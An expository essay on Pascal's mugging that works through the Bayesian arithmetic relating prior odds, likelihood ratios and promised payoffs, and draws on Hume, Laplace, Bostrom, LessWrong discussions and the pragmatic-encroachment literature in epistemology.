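# How much evidence a promise of enormous payoff requires

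## The maxim about extraordinary claims, and the offer that tests it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A stranger makes an offer or a threat whose payoff is finite but enormous, and whose chance of being genuine is tiny. An agent who weighs outcomes by their probabilities seems bound to accept, yet hardly anyone thinks accepting is sensible. The puzzle involves two principles that many people hold at once. Under the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, the agent should send the stranger away until he brings proof. Under the rule of maximizing expected utility, a large enough payoff makes up for almost any low probability. How much evidence the agent should require depends on how these principles are reconciled.

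### The maxim and its Bayesian form

The familiar wording comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who used it in *Broca's Brain* (1979) while discussing levitation, alien visitors, astral projection and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. The idea is much older. David Hume argued in "Of Miracles" (1748) that testimony can establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who also studied the reliability of testimony about improbable events, wrote early in the nineteenth century that the stranger the event, the stronger the proof it needs. He defined an extraordinary event as one that belongs to a class with very few members, such as drawing the one black ball from an urn of a million balls.

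Sagan didn't define "extraordinary", and the geologist David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, thinks the omission has done harm. He argues that critics have used the maxim against hypotheses that are merely new, such as the proposal that a comet or asteroid impact set off a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago. He proposes returning to Hume and reserving the word for claims that a great mass of observation directly contradicts. He adds that extraordinary evidence is just a very large number of observations, not a special kind of evidence.

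Probability theory offers a more exact measure. Start with the prior probability of a claim, meaning its probability before the evidence in question arrives, and write it as odds: a probability of one in ten is odds of 1 to 9. Then ask how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. That number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, sets it out, joins the two by multiplication:

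posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A claim is then extraordinary when its prior odds are very low, and evidence is extraordinary when its likelihood ratio is very high. The likelihood ratio needed to bring a claim to even odds, its "evidence to believe", is the reciprocal of its prior odds.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so it is convenient to count evidence in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, and *n* bits make a ratio of 2 to the power *n*. A claim with odds of a million to one against it needs about 20 bits to reach even odds, because 2 to the power 20 is 1,048,576. Someone who has only 10 bits has improved the odds about a thousandfold, but she still shouldn't believe the claim, because the odds remain roughly a thousand to one against it.

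Ordinary speech often carries more than twenty bits of evidence. Suppose a friend reads out the six-digit number on her library card as 482913. Beforehand, the odds against that number were about a million to one. If it is the right number, she reads it out with a probability of, say, 99%. If it is the wrong number, she must have misread the card (1%) and made this particular mistake out of about a million possible ones, which has a probability of about one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to a hundred million to one, or between 26 and 27 bits, and the listener ends up at 99 to 1 in favour. The essay *strong evidence is common* makes the general point with a simpler example, in which a person who says "I can juggle" has given massive evidence that she can.

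A single sentence was enough evidence here, so Deming's "very large number of observations" can't be the general measure of strength. The sentence was strong evidence because people would rarely hear it if it were false. Raising the probability of the evidence under the claim from 50% to near certainty adds at most one bit, while each halving of its probability under the alternative adds another bit, without limit. By the same measure, "Trust me" is weak evidence, because honest and dishonest strangers both say it.

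Bayes' rule doesn't specify where the prior odds should come from. Deming objects to Laplace's urn example because in science nobody has counted the balls, and the same objection applies to prior odds. The prior is easy to estimate for library cards, but with a stranger who claims magic powers, most of the disagreement will be about the prior.

### Expected utility pulls the other way

The maxim concerns belief, and the standard theory for action is expected utility. For each action open to her, the agent takes every possible outcome, multiplies its utility (a number for how much she values it) by its probability, and adds up the results. She then takes the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a coin toss that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Counting a dollar as one unit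 of utility, the player nets 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails, so with a fair coin the expected utility of playing is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = ½. Staying out is worth 0, so she should play. If the prize were two dollars, the expected utility of playing would also be 0, and she would be indifferent.

For a fixed stake, the larger the prize, the lower the probability needed to break even. If the stake is one dollar, that probability is one half for a two-dollar prize, one in a thousand for a thousand-dollar prize, and one in a million for a million-dollar prize.

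The maxim seems to run in the opposite direction. Grand promises are usually strange, so their prior odds are lower and believing them takes more evidence. In daily life the two rules rarely conflict. Someone who smells faint smoke in a corridor goes to look for a fire she doesn't believe is there, because looking takes little effort and a fire would be terrible. Nobody calls her gullible. The rules conflict when the speaker can make the promise as large as they like without adding any evidence.

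### Five dollars against an up-arrow number of lives

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, named the problem and put the maxim to an extreme test. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to run a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The story assumes that our world is a simulation and that the stranger is in contact with whoever runs it.

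The number is in Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is repeated exponentiation, 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, 7,625,597,484,987 layers high.
- 3^^^^3 is 3^^^(3^^^3), which feeds that tower back into the operation that produced it.

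Four layers of the tower give a number with more than three and a half trillion digits. A fifth layer gives a number with more digits than there are atoms in the known universe (roughly 10^80), and trillions of layers remain.

Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is far less probable than it sounds, but the expected payoff remains enormous. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give 3^^^^3 for practical purposes. Five dollars is negligible by comparison. The number is too large to write in ordinary digits but takes only a few symbols to specify. This was Yudkowsky's theoretical worry, since priors that favour simple hypotheses penalize long descriptions but not large quantities.

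Several readers objected under the post that the threat cancels out, because the stranger is just as likely to kill everyone after taking the money. Another reader answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. Unless the two possibilities are exactly equally likely, the difference between their probabilities, multiplied by 3^^^^3, outweighs everything else in the calculation.

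Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory account of which step to reject. His practical concern was a machine that ran on this kind of calculation. It would lack the human reflex to dismiss the stranger unless somebody could state the principle behind that reflex and program it in.

### A wallet against a thousand quadrillion happy days

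The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the problem as a dialogue with numbers small enough to check by hand. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He promises to come back the next day with double its contents, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal declines. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand, and the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents.

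Pascal has a good answer to this, which is that the mugger is less likely to keep a larger promise. The wallet holds 10 livres. Pascal might give one chance in a thousand to seeing 100 livres tomorrow, but he thinks 20,000 much less likely, and he doubts that the mugger even has that much.

So the mugger offers utility instead of money. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of it. Pascal concedes that his utility function is unbounded and that he values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion. When the mugger asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

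The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, or 1 util. At a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger delivers, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 utils, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet. Pascal finds no flaw in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

Odds of 10 quadrillion to one against correspond to about 53 bits of evidence. By the maxim, Pascal should want that much before he believes the mugger, but he gets only the words "Trust me" and the sight of a pale face, dark eyes and black clothes. The mugger doesn't need to be believed, though. He needs only a probability above zero that stays fixed while he chooses how much to promise, and Pascal supplies one when he agrees to a single figure for *any* promise. When the mugger was offering livres, Pascal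 let the probability depend on the amount. The mugger's case is weakest here, because Pascal may not have had good reason to stop doing so when the offer changed to happy days.

Bostrom's version also shows that the problem doesn't depend on unusual notation. A thousand quadrillion days is an absurd promise, about 200,000 times the present age of the universe, but the number is easy to write down.

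### Why a finite payoff is harder to dismiss

Both stories take their name from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. The important difference is that the wager's prize is infinite, while theirs are finite. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, wagering for God has infinite expected utility whatever finite, positive probability the agent starts from, because any positive probability times infinity is infinity. Some critics doubt that infinite utility makes sense. Others point to rival gods, each offering an infinite reward for different conduct, and it is easy to argue that these rewards cancel because infinities of this kind are all the same size.

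These ways out don't work when the payoffs are finite. When Bostrom's Pascal admits he has doubts about the mathematics of infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Two huge finite payoffs don't cancel when their probabilities differ slightly.

When the prize is finite, the strength of the evidence also matters. Each bit for or against the mugger changes the expected utility of paying him, whereas with an infinite prize, a likelihood ratio of a thousand or of a trillion would leave it unchanged. We can therefore ask for a specific amount of evidence for a promise of a given size.

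### A request for a version precise enough to program

People on the forum LessWrong asked that question in almost these terms at the end of 2011, in response to a fundraising post by Louie Helm (2011) for the Singularity Institute. The institute worked on risks from advanced AI and asked donors to weigh very large stakes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, commented that Helm had mischaracterized his position, and that it was much closer to the maxim than to a policy of disregarding extraordinary claims. The forum member XiXiDu (2011) then asked, in *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, whether people should draw a line somewhere, even an arbitrary one, and refuse to follow their theories past it.

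One participant in the discussion saw nothing wrong with the maxim, and wrote that building a machine sceptical of Pascal's wager seems no harder than building one sceptical of any other unsupported verbal offer. The reply was "Please formulate that maxim precisely enough to program into an AI", in a version that solved the problem. The best formulation available, Bayesian updating from priors that favour simplicity, did not solve it.

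The attempts that followed failed. One contributor pointed out that a machine can't just ignore unsupported offers, because offers are evidence. If a friend phones to say that he is roasting a turkey, the probability that he is doing so rises from under 1% to over 90%, which takes nearly 10 bits of evidence. Another contributor suggested that a claim is extraordinary when acting on it would involve inappropriately high risks. Someone replied by asking whether a passenger who shouts that there is a deer in the road is then making an extraordinary claim, since swerving is dangerous. A third proposal was to let a machine learn from being cheated. But a machine trained that way might also learn to take small sure gains and disregard the rare disaster, so the problem of where to divide sensible caution from folly remained.

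The challenge raises two questions. The first is how the required evidence should scale with the promise. A reader of XiXiDu's post suggested at least halving the probability every time the threatened harm doubles, so that the mugger gains nothing by raising his figure. That would stop him, but it doesn't make the rule a guide to what is true, so the rule would need independent support. The second question is whether some payoffs are so large, or some probabilities so small, that the usual multiplication of probability by payoff no longer applies. XiXiDu was ready to set such a limit by intuition, but a programmer would have to choose a specific number and explain why it wasn't twice as large.

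## How much evidence a promised payoff requires before acting

The forum reader's proposal to halve the probability whenever the threatened harm doubles is a rule for the prior. To see how such a rule changes the amount of evidence an agent should demand, we need a formula relating the price, the promise, the prior and the evidence.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose an agent who accepts an offer gives up *c* units of utility whether or not the offer is genuine, and receives *N* units if it is. Before seeing the evidence, she assigns a prior probability π(*N*) to the hypothesis that she will receive *N* if she accepts. Here π is a function, not the constant, so the prior can depend on the size of the promise. The evidence has a likelihood ratio *L*.

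Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by *L*. When a probability is tiny, it is almost the same number as the odds (one in a million is odds of 1 to 999,999), so the posterior probability is about *L* × π(*N*), provided that this product is still small. The expected payoff is then *N* × *L* × π(*N*). Accepting beats refusing when this exceeds the cost, which means when

*L* > *c* / (*N* × π(*N*))

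The right-hand side is the "evidence to act". The exact expression is [*c* / (*N* − *c*)] × [(1 − π(*N*)) / π(*N*)], which is nearly equal to it when the promise *N* is much larger than the price *c* and the prior π(*N*) is small.

If an offer costs 1, promises a million and has a one-in-a-billion prior probability of being genuine, an agent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, or about 10 bits, before acting. That much evidence raises the probability that the offer is genuine to about one in a million. At that point accepting and refusing have the same expected utility, although an agent who accepts will almost certainly lose her money.

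### Why believing takes more evidence than acting

To bring the same claim to even odds, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 1 / π(*N*), which here is a billion, or 30 bits. Comparing this "evidence to believe" with the evidence to act gives a simple relation:

evidence to act = evidence to believe × *c* / *N*

The gap between the two standards depends only on the ratio of the promised payoff to the price, not on the prior. It is 20 bits when the ratio is a million and 40 bits when it is a trillion.

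Belief and action have different standards of evidence because they require different comparisons. Someone deciding what to believe compares the claim with its denial, and the size of the prize matters only if it affects how probable the claim is. Someone deciding whether to pay also compares the prize with the price. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley describe a standard picture on which rational action depends only on utilities and degrees of belief, so a person can rationally act on something she doesn't know, as the person who checks the corridor for a fire does.

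Someone can therefore accept the maxim as a rule for belief and also maximize expected utility without contradicting herself. She can tell the stranger that she doesn't believe him and still hand him five dollars. Her consistency doesn't make the payment seem any more sensible, so the puzzle remains, now as a question about π(*N*).

### How fast the probability falls as the promise grows

A simple family of priors shows what is at issue. Let

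π(*N*) = *k* / *N*^*a*

Here *k* is the probability that the stranger would keep a promise of one unit, and the exponent *a* fixes how fast the probability falls from there. If the promise grows a hundredfold, the probability falls tenfold when *a* is 1/2, a hundredfold when *a* is 1, and ten-thousandfold when *a* is 2. Putting this prior into the break-even condition gives

*L* > (*c* / *k*) × *N*^(*a* − 1)

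The table takes a price of 1 and sets *k* at one in a thousand.

| Exponent *a* | Standard | *N* = 10^4 | *N* = 10^6 | *N* = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | to act | 10 | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| 1/2 | to believe | 10^5 | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| 1 | to act | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | to believe | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^15 |
| 2 | to act | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^15 |
| 2 | to believe | 10^11 | 10^15 | 10^27 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *k* or *a* for strangers' promises, and real probabilities needn't follow a curve of this shape.

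When *a* is 1/2, larger promises need less evidence. At a million units the required ratio is 1, so the agent breaks even with no evidence. At a trillion units it is 1/1,000. A required ratio below 1 means that the offer is worth accepting on the prior alone and would remain so after some evidence against it. At a trillion units, the agent would become indifferent only after learning something a thousand times more probable if the stranger is a fraud than if he is honest.

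In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal calculates that the mugger's final offer has an expected payoff of 100 times the value of his wallet. He should therefore pay unless further evidence is more than 100 times as probable if the mugger is lying as if he is telling the truth. Suppose a passer-by had identified the mugger as a known swindler, and this testimony was 50 times as probable if the mugger was lying. By his own calculation, Pascal should still have paid.

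When *a* is 1, the probability of a promise falls in exact proportion to its size. The mugger therefore gains nothing by naming a larger number, but the agent doesn't need more evidence to act on it either. Ten bits of evidence are enough whether the promise is ten thousand units or a trillion. The forum reader's halving rule sets *a* to 1. The agent demands more evidence for a larger promise only when *a* is above 1.

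The evidence needed to believe the promise, by contrast, rises with its size for all three exponents. The maxim that extraordinary offers require extraordinary evidence therefore holds for belief as long as larger promises are less probable, but applying it to action requires the stronger assumption that the prior probability falls faster than the payoff grows. For priors of any other shape, the evidence needed to act likewise depends on whether the product *N* × π(*N*) rises, stays level or falls as the promise grows.

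### Arguments about the right rate

Pascal assigns the same probability to every promise, however large, which amounts to setting *a* at zero. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this to a game in which one player names a number *n*, the other then names a number *m*, and the second player wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. Few people would agree to go first. On this view, the mistake is to settle on a probability before hearing how much is promised.

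A forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, replies that the odds of the mugger delivering needn't depend on how much he offers. He would use the same magic to produce any amount of happiness, so what matters is whether he has the magic. This is a good reply as far as it goes, because magic has no obvious equivalent to the limited purse that made 20,000 livres less likely than 100. But the amount could still affect whether the magic reaches that far and whether he would bother to use it as promised.

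The reply succeeds completely only if the agent gives some fixed positive probability *q* to the hypothesis that the mugger can and will deliver any amount he names. The prior then never falls below *q*, and she should pay without further evidence for any promise larger than *c* / *q*. Even if *q* is one in 10^30, he need only promise more than 10^30 units. To stop him, she must give that hypothesis zero probability while still giving every particular finite promise some chance. This is consistent, because *k* / *N* is positive for every *N* but approaches zero as *N* grows. It is harder to say whether she has good reason to assign probabilities this way.

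The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* sorts priors into the same three kinds and argues for the proportional one, *a* = 1. It argues against smaller exponents because the mugger can succeed by raising his offer. In the table, an agent with *a* = 1/2 and no evidence turns down ten thousand units, but the same agent would accept an offer above a million. Against larger exponents, the essay argues that the mugger can break his offer into pieces. With *a* = 2, the evidence needed to accept a promise of a million units for a price of 1 is a billion. But if the mugger splits this offer into a million separate promises of one unit, each priced at a millionth of a unit, the agent accepts them all without evidence. Each promise has a probability of one in a thousand, so its expected payoff is a thousand times its price.

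*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* claims that a proportional prior avoids this trap because the expected payoffs add up to the same total however the mugger divides the offer. The arithmetic above doesn't support this. For a promise of one unit, the probability is *k* whatever the exponent, so the agent with *a* = 1 also accepts the million small promises, even though she would require a ratio of 1,000 for the single large one. Both agents need to treat a million small promises from one man as a promise of a million. Once they do, splitting the offer gives no reason to prefer *a* = 1.

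The essay also argues that a proportional agent can lose only a limited amount. Each time the mugger fails to deliver, she lowers *k*, and eventually she refuses him whatever he promises. This is an advantage over agents with smaller exponents, because he can always offset their lower *k* by promising more, but agents with larger exponents have it too.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue and show how awkward it is to pick a rate. Their Pascal refuses to name odds for "any promise". Instead he offers a function for the probability of receiving *x* days of bliss:

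1 / (10^6 × (*x* + 1,000))

He says this "decreases just as fast as the days of bliss increase", which is true only of large promises. If the wallet is still worth one happy day, the evidence needed to act is about 11 million for a promise of a hundred days and 2 million for a thousand days. Pascal therefore becomes easier to persuade as the promise grows to about a thousand days, beyond which the evidence needed levels off towards a million, or 20 bits.

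The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged that whenever the mugger promises *x* days, 2^*x* other muggers silently promise the same. The total promised now grows exponentially with *x*, while the probability Pascal assigns falls only in proportion to *x*. Pascal responds by putting 2^*x* in the denominator of his probability function. The mugger asks what reason he has for the new function, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal admits that he has no clear idea.

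This objection applies to anyone who picks an exponent because it gives the right answer about muggers. A prior is supposed to express how probable something is, and an agent who adjusts it to avoid paying the mugger is letting her preferences influence it. The maxim's defender needs an independent reason for the prior to fall steeply as the promised payoff grows, such as the rarity of being in a position to help a great many people.

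### Higher stakes in the theory of knowledge

The common-sense view that we need better evidence when more is at stake seems to support the maxim. The philosopher Richard Rudner wrote in 1953 that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. In recent decades, several epistemologists have extended this idea to knowledge, under the name "pragmatic encroachment".

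In *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath introduce the idea with two cases from Keith DeRose. In both, he drives past his bank on a Friday, sees long queues, and recalls that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, it seems right for him to say that he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If an important cheque will bounce unless he deposits his pay by Monday, the same memory no longer seems good enough. DeRose explains the difference by arguing that the meaning of "know" changes with the speaker's situation. Fantl and McGrath, like Jason Stanley, hold that whether he knows can itself depend on the stakes.

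On Stanley's view, raising the stakes can change a person's evidence and probabilities as well, so a huge offer might alter π(*N*) and *L*. Fantl and McGrath find this implausible. They point out that when someone offers you a high-stakes bet that a die will land on six, the chance of a six doesn't seem to drop.

In these cases, "stakes" mostly means the cost of being wrong. In Eaton and Pickavance's *Wagering on Pragmatic Encroachment*, a captain with 200 passengers is 90% confident that her ship is seaworthy. Sailing on time is worth +10 if the ship is seaworthy and −10,000 if it isn't. Checking first is worth −10 if the ship is seaworthy, because of the delay, and −200 if it isn't. The expected utility of sailing is −991 and that of checking is −29, so she should check. Sailing becomes the better choice only when her confidence exceeds 490/491. A passer-by with the same 90% confidence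 can reasonably bet five dollars that the ship will stay afloat. If pragmatic encroachment is correct, he may know that the ship is seaworthy even though she doesn't.

The captain needs odds of 490 to 1 and has odds of 9 to 1, so she is short by a likelihood ratio of about 54, or nearly 6 bits. The 490 is what she loses by sailing in a bad ship instead of checking it (9,800) divided by what she gains by sailing in a good one (20). Doubling the loss would double the odds she needs, and doubling the gain would halve them. In the break-even formula, a higher cost of error, *c*, raises the odds required, while a larger promise, *N*, lowers them. Someone who demands more evidence from the mugger because of "high stakes" has confused the two, since the agent can lose only five dollars.

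Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, gives an example that is almost a mugging in reverse. Blaise has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, and a supernatural visitor offers him a bet on that date. If the date is right, an infant somewhere gets one second of joy, but if it is wrong, all of humanity suffers for eternity. Even though Blaise has excellent evidence, accepting is a terrible idea because the gain is trivial and the possible harm is immense. Weatherson thinks such an offer can make someone lose knowledge. He reports that most philosophers who write on these cases disagree and think Blaise still knows the date but shouldn't take the risk. The break-even formula gives the same result on either view.

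Some defenders of pragmatic encroachment think the slogan that higher stakes make knowledge harder to have goes too far. Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, treat it as one of the thoughts behind the view. Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, reply that they have never held it, and claim only that *some* pairs of cases differ in knowledge because of a difference in stakes. Part of the argument concerns rewards. Suppose a traveller isn't sure enough that a train stops at her station to risk boarding it, and someone then offers her Super Bowl tickets if she boards. Boarding may now be the better choice, but it would be bizarre if the offer gave her knowledge of where the train stops. Fantl and McGrath answer that a reward can make boarding worthwhile without entitling her to rely on the train stopping at her station, so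 a large prize lowers the evidence she needs to act but not the evidence she needs to believe.

A huge promise does raise the standard for knowledge in one way, which favours the mugger. In *Pragmatic Encroachment and Theistic Knowledge*, Benton considers stakes that include missing out on a great good as well as losing what one has. If God exists and rewards believers, an atheist misses something immense by being wrong. Given pragmatic encroachment, Benton argues, it would be harder to know that there is no God than to know that there is one. Eaton and Pickavance defend a similar conclusion without endorsing encroachment. By the same reasoning, the mugger's promise makes it harder to know that he is lying. To refuse him on grounds of expected utility, an agent must think the chance that he will deliver is below *c* / *N*. If he offers a trillion times the price, she has to be more than 99.9999999999%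 sure that he won't deliver.

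## Why a larger promise can be weaker testimony

A promise is a form of testimony, and the amount promised can affect how strong it is as evidence. If people who can't deliver are more inclined than others to name enormous sums, the size of an enormous offer is evidence that it won't be kept. An agent then has a reason, independent of her wish to keep her money, to doubt a large promise. The strength of that reason depends on why people are right to believe some very improbable reports and reject others, a question that arose in the eighteenth-century dispute over Hume's essay on miracles.

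### A newspaper and a winning ticket

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication after Bayes died. In *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, Stigler (2018) attributes about half of the text to Price, including all the numerical examples, and argues that Price did this work to refute Hume. Price did not mention this aim when the essay appeared in 1763, but he stated it in his 1767 book, *Four Dissertations*.

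Hume's test compares the improbability of an event with the improbability that the witness is wrong. Price objected that we believe newspapers about lotteries. A reader who sees the winning number in print has good reason to believe it, even though the odds against any particular ticket are far longer than the odds against a newspaper making a mistake. In Victor Reppert's modern version, a newspaper reports that he has won the lottery. His chance of winning was smaller than the share of the paper's reports that are wrong, so on a simple comparison of the two, readers should not believe the report. Reppert finds this conclusion implausible.

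The simple comparison uses the wrong error rate. The relevant rate is how often the newspaper would print this particular number by mistake, as with the friend's library card. This reasoning assumes that the newspaper is no more likely to print one wrong number than another. A similar assumption would fail if Reppert told a creditor that he had won, because he would have a motive to make that particular claim even if it were false. The creditor would be right to want to see the ticket.

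*The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) reports that Price also thought Hume had underestimated how several independent, fallible witnesses could together overcome a great improbability. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman judges that Price's reply gave Hume more pause than George Campbell's better-known one. Earman holds that any theory of evidence must allow that testimony could in principle establish a resurrection or the landing of a UFO, but should still give little credence to most of the actual reports. The lottery case supports the first requirement. To meet the second, we need to know how a miracle differs from a ticket number, since both are improbable.

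### Two reports with the same prior probability

Laplace answers this with two urns in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). The first contains a thousand numbered slips. Someone draws one, and a witness who lies one time in ten says it was number 79.

This announcement could have come about in two ways. Number 79 may have come up (probability 1/1000) and the witness told the truth (9/10), which has a combined probability of 9/10,000. Or another number may have come up (999/1000), and the witness decided to deceive (1/10) and happened to choose 79 from the 999 numbers still in the urn (1/999), which has a combined probability of 1/10,000. The first explanation is nine times as probable as the second, so the probability that 79 came up is 9/10, the same as the witness's reliability. The improbability of drawing 79 does not affect the answer because a liar could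 have named any of 998 other false numbers.

The second urn contains 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces that the ball drawn was white. Drawing the white ball is exactly as improbable as drawing number 79 was, but a witness who lies about a black ball can only say that it was white. The probability that the ball was black and the witness lied is therefore 999/1000 × 1/10, or 999/10,000, and the probability that the ball really was white is 9/1008, less than 1%. With a million balls, only one of them white, it would be 9 in 1,000,008.

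The report of number 79 is 8,991 times as probable if it is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio amounts to about 13 bits of evidence. The ratio for the report of a white ball is only 9, or about 3 bits. Both claims start at odds of 999 to 1 against, and the witness is equally honest in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often a lying witness would give the same report.

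### A witness with something to gain

A witness's interest in one number has the same effect as having few false things to say. Laplace supposes that the witness has staked money on number 79, or hopes people will think he has won, so that when he lies there is one chance in nine that he names it. The probability that 79 came up then falls from 9/10 to 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace adds that this interest might make the witness more truthful when 79 does come up, because he would be eager to say so. Even if he were perfectly truthful in that case, the probability would rise only to 10/121. If he named 79 every time he lied, the calculation would be the same as for the white ball and give 9/1008.

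Interest also undoes the benefit of having several witnesses. In another of Laplace's examples, two witnesses with reliabilities of 9/10 and 7/10 both announce number 2 from an urn of a hundred. If they haven't conspired, the probability that they are right is 2079/2080, because two liars would seldom pick the same false number. But suppose each of them would always name number 2 when lying. The probability that they are right is then 63/360, or 17.5%, far below the reliability of either witness.

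An offer of money or happy days resembles an urn in which the liar wants to name the largest number. Let the urn hold *n* numbers, let *r* be the probability that the witness tells the truth, and let him name the top number whenever he lies. Then the probability that the top number really came up is

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(*n* − 1))

For Laplace's witness, with *r* = 9/10, this simplifies to 9/(*n* + 8). Suppose the agent receives *n* units if the top number came up and nothing otherwise. The table compares what the announcement is worth to her when liars choose at random and when they always choose the top number.

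| Numbers in the urn | Probability, liars choose at random | Expected payoff | Probability, liars always name the top | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 0.89% | 8.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 900,000 | 0.0009% | 9.00 |

When liars choose at random, the expected payoff grows in proportion to the promise. When they always name the top number, it levels off at *r*/(1 − *r*), here 9, as the urn grows. If the agent trusts a stranger only one time in a thousand, the limit is 1/999 of a unit, so she should refuse to pay a full unit whatever number he names.

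This is an independent argument for letting the probability of delivery fall in proportion to the promise, the case in which the exponent *a* equals 1. The rate follows from the individual rarity of larger numbers and the tendency of liars to favor them, so it was not chosen to defeat muggers.

The argument doesn't take *a* above 1, though. A liar can at most name the top number every time, which cancels the growth of the payoff but doesn't outweigh it. If his chance of naming the top number instead shrinks as the urn grows, say as one over the square root of *n*, the expected payoff grows roughly as the square root of *n*, and a large enough promise will persuade the agent to act. For the agent to demand *more* evidence before acting on a larger promise, either large amounts must be rarer than in Laplace's urn, where every number is equally likely, or people must become less honest as the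 amounts grow.

### Laplace's answer to Pascal's wager

Laplace used this analysis against Pascal, working from the mathematician John Craig's version of the wager. In it, witnesses declare, on God's authority, that anyone who follows a certain rule will enjoy infinitely many happy lives. As in the usual version, the expected advantage of following the rule seems infinite unless the probability that the witnesses are right is infinitely small.

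Laplace replies that the witnesses "exaggerate their promises beyond all limits", and that the exaggeration weakens their testimony until its probability is infinitely small or zero. He compares them to a witness who has a great interest in announcing the highest number in an urn. He assumes that if such a witness deceives, there is one chance in two that he names this number. The probability that the announcement is true is then less than

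1 / (1 + *n*(1 − *r*)/2)

where 1 − *r* is the probability of falsehood before the witness has announced anything. Next he lets the numbers in the urn stand for all the possible numbers of happy lives, of which there are infinitely many. The probability becomes infinitely small, and when he multiplies it by the infinite reward, "infinity would disappear from the product". He concludes that this destroys Pascal's argument.

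Without the infinity, the expected reward is finite, and one must still decide whether to accept the offer. On Laplace's assumptions, the expected reward approaches 2*r*/(1 − *r*) happy lives. If the witnesses are as reliable as the one at the urn, that is 18 happy lives, which is well worth a lifetime of piety. If they are truthful one time in a thousand, it is about 1/500 of a life, and most people would refuse. So the decision depends on how honest the witnesses are and how much one must give up to obey them, as with any ordinary offer.

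A more serious difficulty is that Laplace treats every number of happy lives as equally likely, which makes eternity only one possibility among infinitely many. A believer could reasonably answer that if God exists and rewards people at all, eternity is one of the more natural rewards for him to give, and certainly more natural than 4,117 lives. If eternity has a fixed prior probability of, say, one in a million, the witnesses' interest in announcing it can lower that probability but not to zero, so the expected reward is still infinite. Laplace's reply therefore works only if the prior probability of each reward already shrinks as the range of possible rewards grows.

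### Whether people can do what they say

Baumann, who objected that Pascal names a probability before hearing the promise, also argues that a promise is less likely to be kept the larger it is. His reply is about keeping promises rather than reporting lotteries. He notices that when Pascal gives larger sums of money lower odds, Bostrom's mugger changes the subject to magic and never objects.

When a man in an alley promises money, he is less likely to pay a larger sum. He is less likely to have it, and if he does, he has more to gain by breaking his word. Liars' preference for big numbers is a separate reason for doubt, and all three can act together. The probability that he will pay might therefore easily fall faster than the promised sum grows, as the maxim requires. The same reasons apply to real frauds, in which the fraudster can name any sum.

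Others had proposed giving a low prior probability to any state of affairs in which a great many people come to harm. In an October 2007 comment under Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such states have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Pascal's Mugging*).

The two proposals can give quite different results. An agent may believe that the universe is enormous and that there is a one-in-ten chance that 10^20 people are suffering somewhere in it. That belief alone gives her no reason to pay the stranger, because the benefit of paying depends on how much it would lower that chance. If paying would lower it by 10^-25, the expected number of people spared is a hundred-thousandth of a person. Under Hanson's suggestion, she can take vast amounts of suffering seriously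 while doubting that the stranger asking for five dollars has any influence over it.

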